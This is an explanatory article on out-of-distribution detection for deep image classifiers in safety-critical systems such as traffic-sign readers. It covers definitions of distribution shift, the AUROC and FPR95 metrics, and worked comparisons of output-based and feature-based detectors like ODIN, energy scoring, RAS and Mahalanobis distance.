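# Out-of-distribution detection in supervised deep learning and its use in safety-critical systems

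## What out-of-distribution detection is

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, that an input does not come from the same distribution as the model's training data. The models are mostly deep neural networks built by supervised learning, in which people label a large set of examples with the correct answers and a training algorithm adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. Such a network can be very accurate on new inputs that resemble its training examples, but its accuracy on other inputs is unknown, and it still returns an answer for them. A wrong answer in a car or a diagnostic tool can injure someone, so engineers want a detector alongside the network that can reject the prediction, hand the case to a person or put the system into a safe mode.

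### A classifier has to pick something

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a University of York review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli, gives the example of a network that reads traffic signs for a car sold in Europe. The network is a classifier, which means it assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes, here the signs in its training data. The list has no entry for "something else", so if the camera picks up a Chinese sign, or an advertisement on the back of a lorry, the output is still one of the European signs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that has learned only cats and dogs. It may confidently put an airplane in one of the two classes if the airplane happens to contain the features that separate cats from dogs.

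It helps to see where the confidence comes from. An image enters the network as pixel values, and layer after layer of arithmetic turns them into other numbers. The numbers that come out of the last layer but one are the *features*, often several hundred or a few thousand of them, and training pushes them to carry whatever helps tell the known classes apart. The final layer combines the features into one raw score per class, the *logits*. The *softmax* function then converts the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

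p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose there are only three classes (stop, give way, no entry) and a foreign sign produces logits of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. They have to add up to 100%, whatever the image shows. Because the exponential grows so fast, increasing the first logit from 4 to 5 raises the probability of "stop" to 97.6%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed pure random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and the predicted digit received an average probability of 91%.

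### What counts as out of distribution

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. "Distribution" here covers inputs and labels together, so a change can affect how often each kind of image x appears, which label y goes with it, or both.

Fog causes a *covariate shift*. The images look different, but a stop sign in fog is still a stop sign, so p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues list other causes, including blurred cameras, more rain than the designers anticipated, and owners taking their cars to another country.

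The Chinese sign is a *semantic shift*: what the image shows has changed, and the correct label is not on the network's list, so no amount of robustness to weather will produce it. (Hodge and colleagues use the term a little more widely. For them it also covers a change in what an existing label means, as when an authority redefines a sign.)

The rare sign is hard to class as ID or OOD if it occurs in only a handful of training images, too few for the network to have learned it. By the definition above it is ID, since the training distribution occasionally produces it. Li and colleagues also point out that an outlier from a sparse region of the training data need not mean that the distribution has shifted. Hodge and colleagues nevertheless class the sign as OOD with respect to the model, though still inside the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the designers intend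 the system to work. Both readings are defensible, but a detector that passes a test under one may fail under the other. If the sign is absent from the training set, both readings class it as OOD, and the case is a semantic shift like the Chinese sign.

OOD inputs also differ in how far they are from the training data. *Near-OOD* inputs closely resemble it, as a foreign warning triangle does, while *far-OOD* inputs plainly differ from it, as the lorry advertisement does. The line between the two is partly a matter of convention. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a broad benchmark of detectors. When the ID data is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks, the benchmark classes photographs of other objects as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. For ImageNet-1K, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes,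 the researchers could not draw the line by meaning, so they sorted the OOD datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD inputs in the ImageNet-1K part of the benchmark are therefore harder to detect by definition.

Researchers mostly think a detector should not flag the foggy stop sign. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), describes semantic shift as the mainstream target and the detection of covariate shift as controversial, because a good classifier should keep working when only appearances change. Zhang and colleagues go further and call covariate-shifted images ID, on the grounds that a blurry dog is still a dog. However, covariate shift often ruins accuracy too, and in some settings (Yang and colleagues mention medical images) one may want a model that answers only on data exactly like its training data. To accommodate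 both views, Yang and colleagues offer a looser definition, under which an input is OOD if the model cannot, or should not try to, generalize to it. OOD status then depends on the application. For the sign reader, light mist is probably ID and fog that hides the sign is probably OOD, but the mathematics does not determine the cutoff between them.

Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work, including the field's seminal papers, so they wrote their own. A distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if, for any share δ below 1, some region of inputs and labels holds more than δ of the new distribution's probability and an arbitrarily small amount of the training distribution's. In other words, the two distributions hardly overlap. Photographs of cars are OOD relative to a dataset of animals. Fog does not obviously qualify if a few training images were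 foggy, and neither does the rare sign. The definition therefore suits new classes far better than gradual changes in appearance.

Several related fields work on nearly the same problem. *Anomaly detection* looks for any departure from a predefined normal state and treats all the normal data as a single group, so it doesn't need a classifier. *Open-set recognition* requires a classifier to label known classes correctly and detect unknown ones. Yang and colleagues regard this as the same problem as OOD detection, though usually tested differently, whereas Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the term only for detecting new classes within the same domain. *OOD generalization* aims to classify the foggy stop sign correctly instead of flagging it.

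### A score and a threshold

Almost every detector has the same outer form. It computes a number S(x) for the input x, the *OOD score*, and compares it with a threshold λ:

reject x if S(x) > λ; otherwise accept it and use the classifier's prediction.

Methods differ in how they compute the score S, which may come from the softmax probabilities, the logits, the features or a separate model of the input data. A *post-hoc* detector computes S from a trained network without changing the network. Here a higher score always means a more unfamiliar input. Many papers use the opposite convention, and changing the sign of their scores converts them to this one.

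Choosing the threshold involves a trade-off, because lowering it makes the detector catch more foreign signs but also reject more ordinary ones that the network would have read correctly. Since nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs will turn up, researchers often compare detectors by fixing the share of ID inputs to keep and counting how many OOD inputs get through.

### AUROC and FPR95, worked out

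Suppose the detector scores twenty ID signs and five foreign ones. Sixteen of the ID signs are clean and well lit and score between 1 and 20. The other four, dirty or half hidden, score 35, 45, 55 and 80. The foreign signs score 30, 50, 60, 70 and 90. (All these numbers are invented.)

The first standard metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches against the share of ID inputs that it wrongly rejects, across all thresholds. Hendrycks and Gimpel also describe the area as the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input, so one can compute it by counting the pairs where this holds.

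| Score of the foreign sign | ID signs with a lower score (of 20) |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 16 |
| 50 | 18 |
| 60 | 19 |
| 70 | 19 |
| 90 | 20 |

The right-hand column adds up to 92 out of 5 × 20 = 100 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, on which 0.9 or higher is excellent.

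FPR95 measures performance at one threshold instead of all of them. Keeping 95% of the ID signs means accepting nineteen of the twenty, so the threshold is just above 55 and the detector rejects only the ID sign at 80. It also rejects the foreign signs at 60, 70 and 90 but accepts those at 30 and 50, so the FPR95 is two out of five, or 40%. A detector with an "excellent" AUROC can therefore still accept many foreign signs.

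FPR stands for false positive rate, and papers disagree on which class is positive. Li and colleagues fix the share of ID inputs accepted at 95% and report the share of OOD inputs that the detector mistakes for ID, as in the calculation above. This in effect treats ID as positive, as Yang and colleagues also do when they set out the metrics of anomaly detection. Zhang and colleagues state that OOD is positive and define FPR@95 as the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. Read literally, this is the share of *ID* inputs that the detector rejects when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the *OOD* inputs. With five foreign signs, catching at least 95% means catching all five, so the threshold has to drop to just below 30. The detector then rejects four of the twenty ID signs, those at 35, 45, 55 and 80, so the "FPR95" is 20%.

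So the same scores give 40% or 20% depending on a convention that a reader can easily miss. One number measures missed foreign signs and the other measures false alarms. The convention also matters for safety requirements. Hodge and colleagues recommend that a safety requirement for a detector be measurable, for instance a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%. A supplier could meet or miss such a requirement depending on which class the contract defines as positive. From here on, FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold keeps 95% of ID inputs, except where the text notes that a source reverses the roles.

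AUROC does not depend on which class is treated as positive. If the two classes swap roles and the scores change sign, every correctly ordered pair stays correctly ordered, so the value is identical, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note. A third metric they used, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), does depend on the choice, because precision depends on how common the positive class is in the test. When they tested a CIFAR-10 classifier against photographs of scenes, the AUPR was 89% with ID as positive and 97% with OOD as positive. Random guessing would have scored 33% and 67%, respectively.

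### Where the problem came from

Statisticians have studied outliers for decades, but the deep-learning version of the problem is recent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Amodei and colleagues, devoted a section to models that are trained on one distribution and have to work on another. One example was a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which performs badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its errors. Another was an imagined cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash one with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model that often performs well on the new distribution and "knows when it is performing badly".

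They were sceptical of simple fixes. Giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new data can correct for a covariate shift, but only if p(y|x) has stayed the same. They pointed out that nobody can test this assumption, so the model may fail silently. They also asked what to do after a detection. Asking a human is the natural response, but it may not be possible when time is short.

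Hendrycks and Gimpel turned the second request into an experimental task a few months later. Their detector, still the usual baseline, takes the probability of the winning class (the *maximum softmax probability*) and flags inputs for which it is low. This can work even though the noise scored 91%, because a detector only needs to rank inputs correctly, and genuine digits tended to score higher still. The AUROC for digits against that noise was 0.90. They also made testing easier by reusing existing datasets, with one as ID and another as OOD. Results varied widely. The CIFAR-10 classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 against scenes, the digit classifier 0.85 against printed characters, and a grammatical tagger trained on newswire only 0.61 against weblog text, which is close in style to its training data.

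*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". In 2017, Liang and colleagues introduced a detector called ODIN in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. It beat the baseline by a large margin in their own tests, and hundreds of papers followed. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested both detectors on ImageNet-1K. ODIN had a higher AUROC than the baseline on far-OOD images (0.89 against 0.85) and a slightly lower one on near-OOD images (0.75 against 0.76).

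## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a classifier's outputs

The simplest detectors use only the numbers that a classifier computes anyway. The oldest of these scores is the maximum softmax probability with its sign changed:

S(x) = −max_k p_k

The maximum softmax probability does not depend on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score that measures how far the full set of probabilities is from a uniform distribution, but its results were close to those of the maximum. Several later detectors use the logits instead, because they contain information that the softmax discards and that is more useful than this spread.

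### What the softmax discards

Suppose a sign classifier has three classes. One image produces the logits (5, 1, 1) and another produces (9, 5, 5). The winning probability for the first image is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + e¹ + e¹) = 1 / (1 + 2e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.965

and for the second it is exactly the same. Adding 4 to every logit multiplies every exponential by e⁴, which then cancels. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so no score computed from the probabilities can separate these two images, even though every class received a much higher raw score in the second.

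One remedy is to skip the softmax and use the *maximum logit*, S(x) = −max_k z_k, which gives −5 for the first image and −9 for the second. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for a slightly different reason. When a classifier has a thousand classes, many of them look alike, and it may split its probability between two breeds for an ordinary photograph of a dog. With logits of (9, 9, 1), the maximum logit is still 9, but the highest probability is only 0.5, so the softmax score marks the image as unfamiliar even though only the choice of label is in doubt.

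In their tests, the gain appeared mainly on large datasets with hundreds of classes. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC rose only from 0.901 to 0.902. With a ResNet-50, a standard image network, it rose from 0.852 to 0.872 on ImageNet-1K and from 0.760 to 0.858 on Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 categories. However, more than half of the Places365 gain came from one of the five OOD datasets, artificial images of blobs, where the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98. On real scenes from categories outside Places365, it rose from 0.61 to 0.64, which is still poor.

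The maximum logit also works for classifiers that can assign several labels to one image, such as person, bicycle and dog. The softmax does not naturally apply to these classifiers because their label probabilities need not add up to one. Hendrycks and colleagues found that forcing a softmax onto such a classifier lowered AUROC by 19.6% on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, where the maximum logit reached 0.903.

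### ODIN: temperature and a small change to the input

ODIN keeps the softmax and makes two changes to it. It first divides the logits by a *temperature* T:

p_k(x; T) = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Training uses a temperature of T = 1, while ODIN may use a T as high as 1,000. This makes the class probabilities for each input almost equal, but detection only requires ranking inputs by their highest probability, and raising T changes that ranking. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* uses a Taylor expansion to explain why. At a large T, the highest probability depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest logit and the others, whereas at T = 1 it depends mostly on the logits closest to the largest.

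To see why this might help, suppose the classes are dog, cat, car and truck. A picture of a dog gives logits of (9, 8, 0, 0), because dogs look like cats but not like cars or trucks, while an OOD image gives (5, 1, 1, 1). At T = 1, the highest probability is 0.73 for the dog and 0.95 for the OOD image, so the detector ranks them in the wrong order. The average gap between the highest logit and the others is 6.3 for the dog and 4 for the OOD image, which ranks them correctly. These logits are invented, but the paper shows a real dog image and a real OOD image with the same pattern. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes LogitGap, a score that computes the average gap directly.

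ODIN's second change is to the image itself:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p_max(x; T))

The gradient ∇ₓ shows which way to change each pixel to raise the predicted class's probability, and ODIN moves every pixel a tiny step ε in that direction. This raises the log-probability by approximately ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. That sum tends to be larger for ID images than for OOD images, so the step widens the gap between their scores. If ε is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse.

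ODIN cut the FPR95 of a DenseNet classifier from 34.7% to 4.3% with CIFAR-10 as ID data and cropped photographs from Tiny ImageNet as OOD data. With the same datasets, it cut the FPR95 of a Wide ResNet classifier only from 38.9% to 23.4%. A harder test used 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 to train a DenseNet and the other 20 as OOD data. ODIN made little difference in this test, lowering the FPR95 from 84.1% to 81.1%.

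### The energy score

The *energy score* sums the exponentials of the logits and takes the logarithm:

S(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced the log-sum-exp of the logits to OOD detection. The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. It is at least as large as the largest logit and exceeds it by at most log K, where K is the number of classes. For the two sign images it is about 5.04 and 9.04.

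| OOD score | Logits (5, 1, 1) | Logits (9, 5, 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | −0.965 | −0.965 |
| Softmax at T = 1,000 (ODIN without the input step) | −0.334 | −0.334 |
| Average gap (LogitGap) | −4 | −4 |
| Maximum logit | −5 | −9 |
| Energy | −5.04 | −9.04 |

The energy score therefore keeps the overall level of the logits. The softmax loses it by subtraction, since

log p_max = max_k z_k − log Σ_k exp(z_k)

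ID images tend to have high values of both terms on the right, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of what distinguishes these images from OOD images. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave an ID photograph and a picture of a house number winning probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their log-sum-exp values were 11.19 and 7.11.

Using the energy score instead of the softmax lowered the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 51.0% to 33.0%, averaged over six OOD datasets. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six datasets (from 0.885 to 0.852 on textures, and from 0.919 to 0.910 on house numbers). On CIFAR-100, the energy score still accepted 73.6% of OOD images, compared with 80.4% for the softmax.

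The standard training loss does not directly fix the level of the logits. It depends on the logits only through the softmax, so it is the same for (5, 1, 1) and (9, 5, 5) when the first class is correct. Liu and colleagues argue that energy, which depends on this level, is theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs, because training pushes down the energy of ID data. Their argument does not settle whether the level separates ID from OOD inputs, which has to be tested on each network.

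However, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that OOD inputs tend to have flatter logits, with a lower maximum and higher values for the other classes. These higher values make an input look slightly more familiar under the energy score but less familiar under the average gap.

### Editing the features before scoring

Other detectors keep the energy score but change the features that go into it. The final layer computes the logits from the feature vector a as z = Wa + b, where W and b are fixed after training. In many networks each feature first passes through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, and such features are called *rectified*. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the main editing methods while proposing a rival to them:

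- ReAct clips every feature at a ceiling c, so aⱼ becomes min(aⱼ, c). The ceiling is a percentile of the features that the training data produce. The underlying assumption is that OOD inputs trigger abnormally high features, which make the network overconfident.
- ASH sets all but the largest features to zero. The version called ASH-P stops there, while ASH-S multiplies the surviving features by eʳ, where r is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of the surviving ones. (ASH-B, a third version, sets the survivors to a common value.)
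- SCALE multiplies all the features by the same eʳ and removes none. Its theory assumes that ID features have a higher mean than OOD features and the same variance, and that both follow a bell curve with the negative part cut off at zero.

To illustrate the differences, suppose an ID input has the features (3, 3, 2, 2) and an OOD input has (6, 3, 1, 0), so both sum to 10. Suppose also that ReAct clips at 4, and that ASH and SCALE treat the two largest features as the survivors. Then r = 10/6 and eʳ is about 5.3 for the ID input, while r = 10/9 and eʳ is about 3.0 for the OOD input. The sum of the edited features is a crude stand-in for the size of the logits, so a detector should make it larger for the ID input.

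| Edit | Sum for the ID input | Sum for the OOD input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 10 |
| ReAct | 10 | 8 |
| ASH-P | 6 | 9 |
| ASH-S | 31.8 | 27.3 |
| SCALE | 52.9 | 30.4 |

Scaling helps here and pruning alone (ASH-P) hurts because most of the OOD input's total comes from a few large features. If ID inputs were more concentrated than OOD inputs, both effects would reverse.

### Where the assumptions fail

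Guglielmo and Masana checked the theory behind SCALE on the four main setups of the OpenOOD benchmark. The theory requires ID features to have a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation than OOD features, but they did not in three of the four setups. ReAct assumes that OOD inputs have unusually strong top features. This was true on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, but on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 those features were unusually weak. Consistent with this, ReAct did better than the plain energy score in the ImageNet setup and slightly worse in the CIFAR-10 setup.

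A method can still help when its assumption is false. SCALE beat the plain energy score in three of the four setups, so it must have helped in at least two where its condition failed.

The failures are worse when the features are not rectified. Many newer networks use smoother functions than ReLU that let some negative values through, and only two of the ten high-accuracy ImageNet models listed in the paper have features that are never negative. Rectified features always give an r of at least 1, but r can take almost any value when some features are negative. For example, the features (3, 3, −4, −4) add up to −2, so r = −2/6 and the scaling factor eʳ is about 0.72, which shrinks the features instead of enlarging them.

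Guglielmo and Masana's proposed fix, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), ignores the size of the features and keeps their order. Before deployment, a developer runs a set of ID inputs through the network, sorts each input's features by size and averages the sorted lists. The averaged list is a reference profile that gives the typical largest feature, the typical second largest, and so on. During operation, RAS replaces each new input's largest feature with the largest value in the profile, its second largest with the second largest value, and so on, leaving every feature in its original position. If the profile is (4, 3, 2, 1), the features (6, 0, 3, 1) become (4, 1, 3, 2). The network then computes the logits and the energy score as usual.

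After this step, every input has the same set of feature values, and only their arrangement differs. There is no ratio of sums, so negative features cause no special trouble. The table gives the average AUROC over near-OOD and far-OOD datasets for several network designs. ConvNeXt is a modernised convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer.

| ID data and network | Rectified? | Energy | ReAct | ASH-S | SCALE | RAS |
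| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Yes | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.829 | 0.852 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Yes | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.813 | 0.821 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | Yes | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.895 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Yes | 0.840 | 0.872 | 0.897 | 0.904 | 0.866 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | No | 0.768 | 0.843 | 0.562 | 0.591 | 0.838 |
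| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | No | 0.694 | 0.779 | 0.326 | 0.601 | 0.833 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | No | 0.594 | 0.809 | 0.269 | 0.652 | 0.849 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | No | 0.724 | 0.791 | 0.227 | 0.686 | 0.815 |

On the ViT, ASH-S had an AUROC of 0.227, which is far worse than guessing and means it usually ranked ID images as more unfamiliar than OOD ones. The scaling ratio can't fully explain this, because ASH-P doesn't use it and scored 0.223 on the same network. SCALE failed less badly, and on ConvNeXt-B it improved on the plain energy score.

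RAS has the highest AUROC in five of the eight setups and the lowest false positive rate in seven, such as 55.2% on the ViT against 66.2% for ReAct. (OpenOOD reverses the roles of ID and OOD inputs in this metric, so these are probably the shares of ID inputs rejected.) The comparison favours the other methods in one respect, because they ran at their best settings and RAS has no setting to tune. However, RAS lowered the AUROC of plain energy by 0.8 points on SSB-hard, a near-OOD dataset for ImageNet. Most of its gain on ImageNet came from easier data.

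Scaling can also be repaired, as in AdaSCALE, which adjusts the percentile for each input according to how much the features change when the image is altered slightly. In Guglielmo and Masana's comparison, at least one of AdaSCALE's two versions had a higher AUROC than RAS in seven of the eight setups, including all the unrectified ones, but RAS had the lower false positive rate in six.

Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024) write in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that many detectors do not reliably keep their performance across architectures. Djurisic was also the first author of ASH, so this criticism does not come only from competitors. The way a network was trained can also change the ranking of detectors. A team that replaces its classifier therefore has to test the detector again.

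### What the detectors need at run time

All of these detectors are post-hoc, but they need different access to the network. The maximum logit and the energy score need the logits. ReAct, ASH, SCALE and RAS also need the features, and they run the final layer on the edited features. ODIN needs the gradient with respect to the input, which takes a backward pass, and then a second forward pass on the altered image.

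This makes ODIN much slower. Guglielmo and Masana timed the methods on a ResNet-18, and ODIN took 4.86 times as long as plain energy. ReAct took 1.01 times as long, SCALE 1.05 and RAS 1.06. For a camera that must process many frames a second, only ODIN's slowdown is likely to matter.

Tuning data may be harder to obtain than computing time. The maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit and the energy score (which works best at T = 1) need only a threshold, which a developer can set from ID data. RAS needs ID inputs for its profile, but a fairly small sample without labels is enough. ASH and SCALE need a percentile, which developers typically choose using OOD examples.

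ODIN needs values for T and ε. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* chose them separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 images from that dataset and testing on the rest. A deployed system has no such sample of the unfamiliar inputs it will receive. The paper reports that the choice of tuning images seemed not to matter much, but Zhang and colleagues list the paper among earlier works that tuned on test data, which can make results look too good. Their benchmark supplies separate OOD images for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test.

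Some methods cannot be used if the classifier is a commercial service that returns only probabilities. The logarithms of the probabilities give the logits up to an unknown constant, which is enough to compute the average gap or apply a new temperature. The maximum logit and the energy score also require the constant, which cannot be calculated from the probabilities.

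## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a network's internal features

A classifier's final layer may map 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, which discards some differences between inputs. If two feature vectors differ only by a vector v for which Wv = 0, where W is the layer's weight matrix, they produce identical logits, and no score computed from the logits can separate them. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which researchers drastically altered images while changing their features only in such directions. The altered images resembled nothing in the training data, but the classifier stayed highly confident. Detectors that measure the distance between an input's features and the training features can also use these directions, but they can't detect an unfamiliar input that produces the same features as a familiar one.

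### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed measuring the distance to the nearest known class:

1. Average the training features of each class c to get a class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract the class mean from every training image's features, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all the differences. It records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together.
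3. For a new input with features a, compute the squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest.

S(x) = min_c (a − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ_c)

Suppose a sign classifier has only two features. The mean for stop signs is (−6, 0) and the mean for give-way signs is (6, 0). Within each class the features are uncorrelated, with a variance of 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is (horizontal displacement)²/4 + (vertical displacement)²/0.25. Inputs at (8, 0) and (6, 2) are both two units from the give-way mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances from it are 4/4 = 1 and 4/0.25 = 16, because the first is one standard deviation away and the second is four. Both are much further from the stop mean (49 and 52), so their scores are 1 and 16.

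All classes share one covariance matrix because there is too little data to estimate one for each. With 2,048 features the matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, while an ImageNet class has roughly 1,000 images. Even the shared matrix often has no inverse, and *Igeood* (2022) notes that the method then uses a pseudo-inverse.

The distance is a natural score if the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) with the same covariance. Lee and colleagues argued that they might, because Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to exactly the softmax formula. But a softmax classifier need not have Gaussian features. Sun, Ming and colleagues ran a statistical test on a network's features in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) and rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class.

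### Relative Mahalanobis distance

A squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum with one term for each independent direction in feature space. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined these terms for a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as near-OOD data. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, the terms were clearly larger for the OOD images than for the ID images. In the remaining directions, the terms were similar for both groups but made up so much of the total that they obscured the difference.

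Their remedy is to fit one more Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring the labels, and subtract the distance d₀ to it:

S(x) = min_c d_c(x) − d₀(x)

In the two-feature example, if the classes are equally common, the whole training set has mean (0, 0), a horizontal variance of 4 + 36 = 40 and a vertical variance of 0.25.

| Input | Distance to nearest class | Distance to whole set | Relative distance |
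| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odd-looking give-way sign at (6, 1.5) | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
| Foreign sign at (0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Foreign sign at (6, 10) | 400 | 400.9 | −0.9 |

Unlike the plain distance, the relative distance can separate the first two inputs, because it cancels the vertical direction, in which the classes do not differ. The third input is extremely unusual, but only vertically, so the relative distance does not distinguish it from the ordinary sign. The relative distance therefore suits near-OOD inputs better than far-OOD ones.

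In the CIFAR test, the relative distance raised the AUROC from the plain distance's 0.749 to 0.810. Maximum softmax probability had already reached 0.801, so most of the gain only brought the distance method level with it. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on a large dataset on CIFAR-100, the plain distance did slightly better than the relative one (0.944 against 0.931).

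They also found that the plain distance can get worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the classifier improves. For a network that classifies genetic sequences, the plain distance's AUROC fell from 0.662 after 50,000 training steps to 0.531 after 500,000, while the network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative distance's AUROC did not decline in this way.

### Nearest neighbours

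Sun and colleagues dropped the Gaussian assumption altogether. Their detector stores the features of the training images and scores a new input by its distance to the k-th closest one:

S(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z = a/‖a‖

With a small k, a few odd training images can make inputs near them look familiar, while a large k can make inputs from a small but genuine cluster look unfamiliar. Sun and colleagues chose k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet-1K.

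Dividing by ‖a‖ gives every feature vector a length of 1, so only its direction matters. In a network trained with a *contrastive* loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, omitting this step raised the FPR95 on ImageNet-1K by 61 percentage points. ID images had longer feature vectors than OOD images, so without this step two ID vectors could be far apart even when they pointed in similar directions.

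With an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, the nearest-neighbour detector had a better average FPR95 than the energy score (54.7% against 58.4%) but a worse average AUROC (0.844 against 0.862). It did much better on texture images, wrongly accepting 10.9% of them against 53.7% for the energy score, but worse on scenes from Places, where it accepted 78.2% against 64.9%. Contrastive training reduced the nearest-neighbour detector's average FPR95 to 38.5%, but it requires retraining the classifier.

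### When the length of the feature vector misleads

The Mahalanobis distance normally uses unnormalised features. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, investigated why the distance works well on some networks and badly on others that are just as accurate. They tested each of 44 publicly available ImageNet models on five OOD datasets.

If features were Gaussian, all images of a class would have feature vectors of almost the same length, because the squared length is a sum over about a thousand features and their fluctuations largely cancel. In SwinV2-B, a type of vision transformer, the lengths instead varied widely both within and between classes. Images with short vectors received low OOD scores whether they were ID or OOD. Müller and Hein then rescaled the feature vectors of the OOD images. Lengthening the vectors made the images easier to detect and shortening them made detection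 harder, which is good evidence that length itself affects the score.

The fix, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. The table gives the average FPR95 for some of the models.

| Network | Accuracy | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Nearest neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained | 87.1% | 41.6% | 26.7% | 40.0% |
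| ConvNeXtV2-L, pretrained | 88.2% | 27.8% | 18.8% | 30.8% |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained with "augreg" | 84.5% | 25.7% | 28.3% | 54.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 49.5% | 52.0% | 67.8% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 78.7% | 95.5% | 44.5% | 47.0% |
| Average of all 44 | 84.4% | 42.5% | 34.9% | 48.9% |

Normalisation helped 41 of the 44 models. The three exceptions were the ordinary ResNet-50 and two vision transformers trained with "augreg", a mix of data augmentation and regularisation. The transformers' feature lengths were already close to what a Gaussian predicts, so there was little to correct. The mean gain was 7.6 points, or about 6.6 without the contrastive ResNet-50, which improved by 51 points.

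The same mechanism explains why the Mahalanobis detector may accept a plain black image, which produces little activity in the network and hence a short feature vector. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with simple artificial images and counted a test as failed if the FPR95 was 10% or more. The standard detector failed 5 tests on a ConvNeXtV2, 10 on a SwinV2 and 14 on a vision transformer pretrained on captioned images. The normalised version failed none of the tests on these three networks.

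In this study, nearest neighbours did worse than the plain Mahalanobis distance on the ordinary ResNet-50, whereas Sun and colleagues found the opposite (54.7% against 87.4%). The two studies used different OOD datasets, and their ResNet-50s differed in accuracy and so presumably in training. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) isolated the effect of training by testing 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways, using eight OOD datasets. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the standard model's 76.2% and then tended to fall slightly. Some methods that raise accuracy, such as training on blended images, compressed the features and made ID and OOD inputs overlap more. This hurt detectors based on outputs or particular activation levels more than those based on the geometry of the features.

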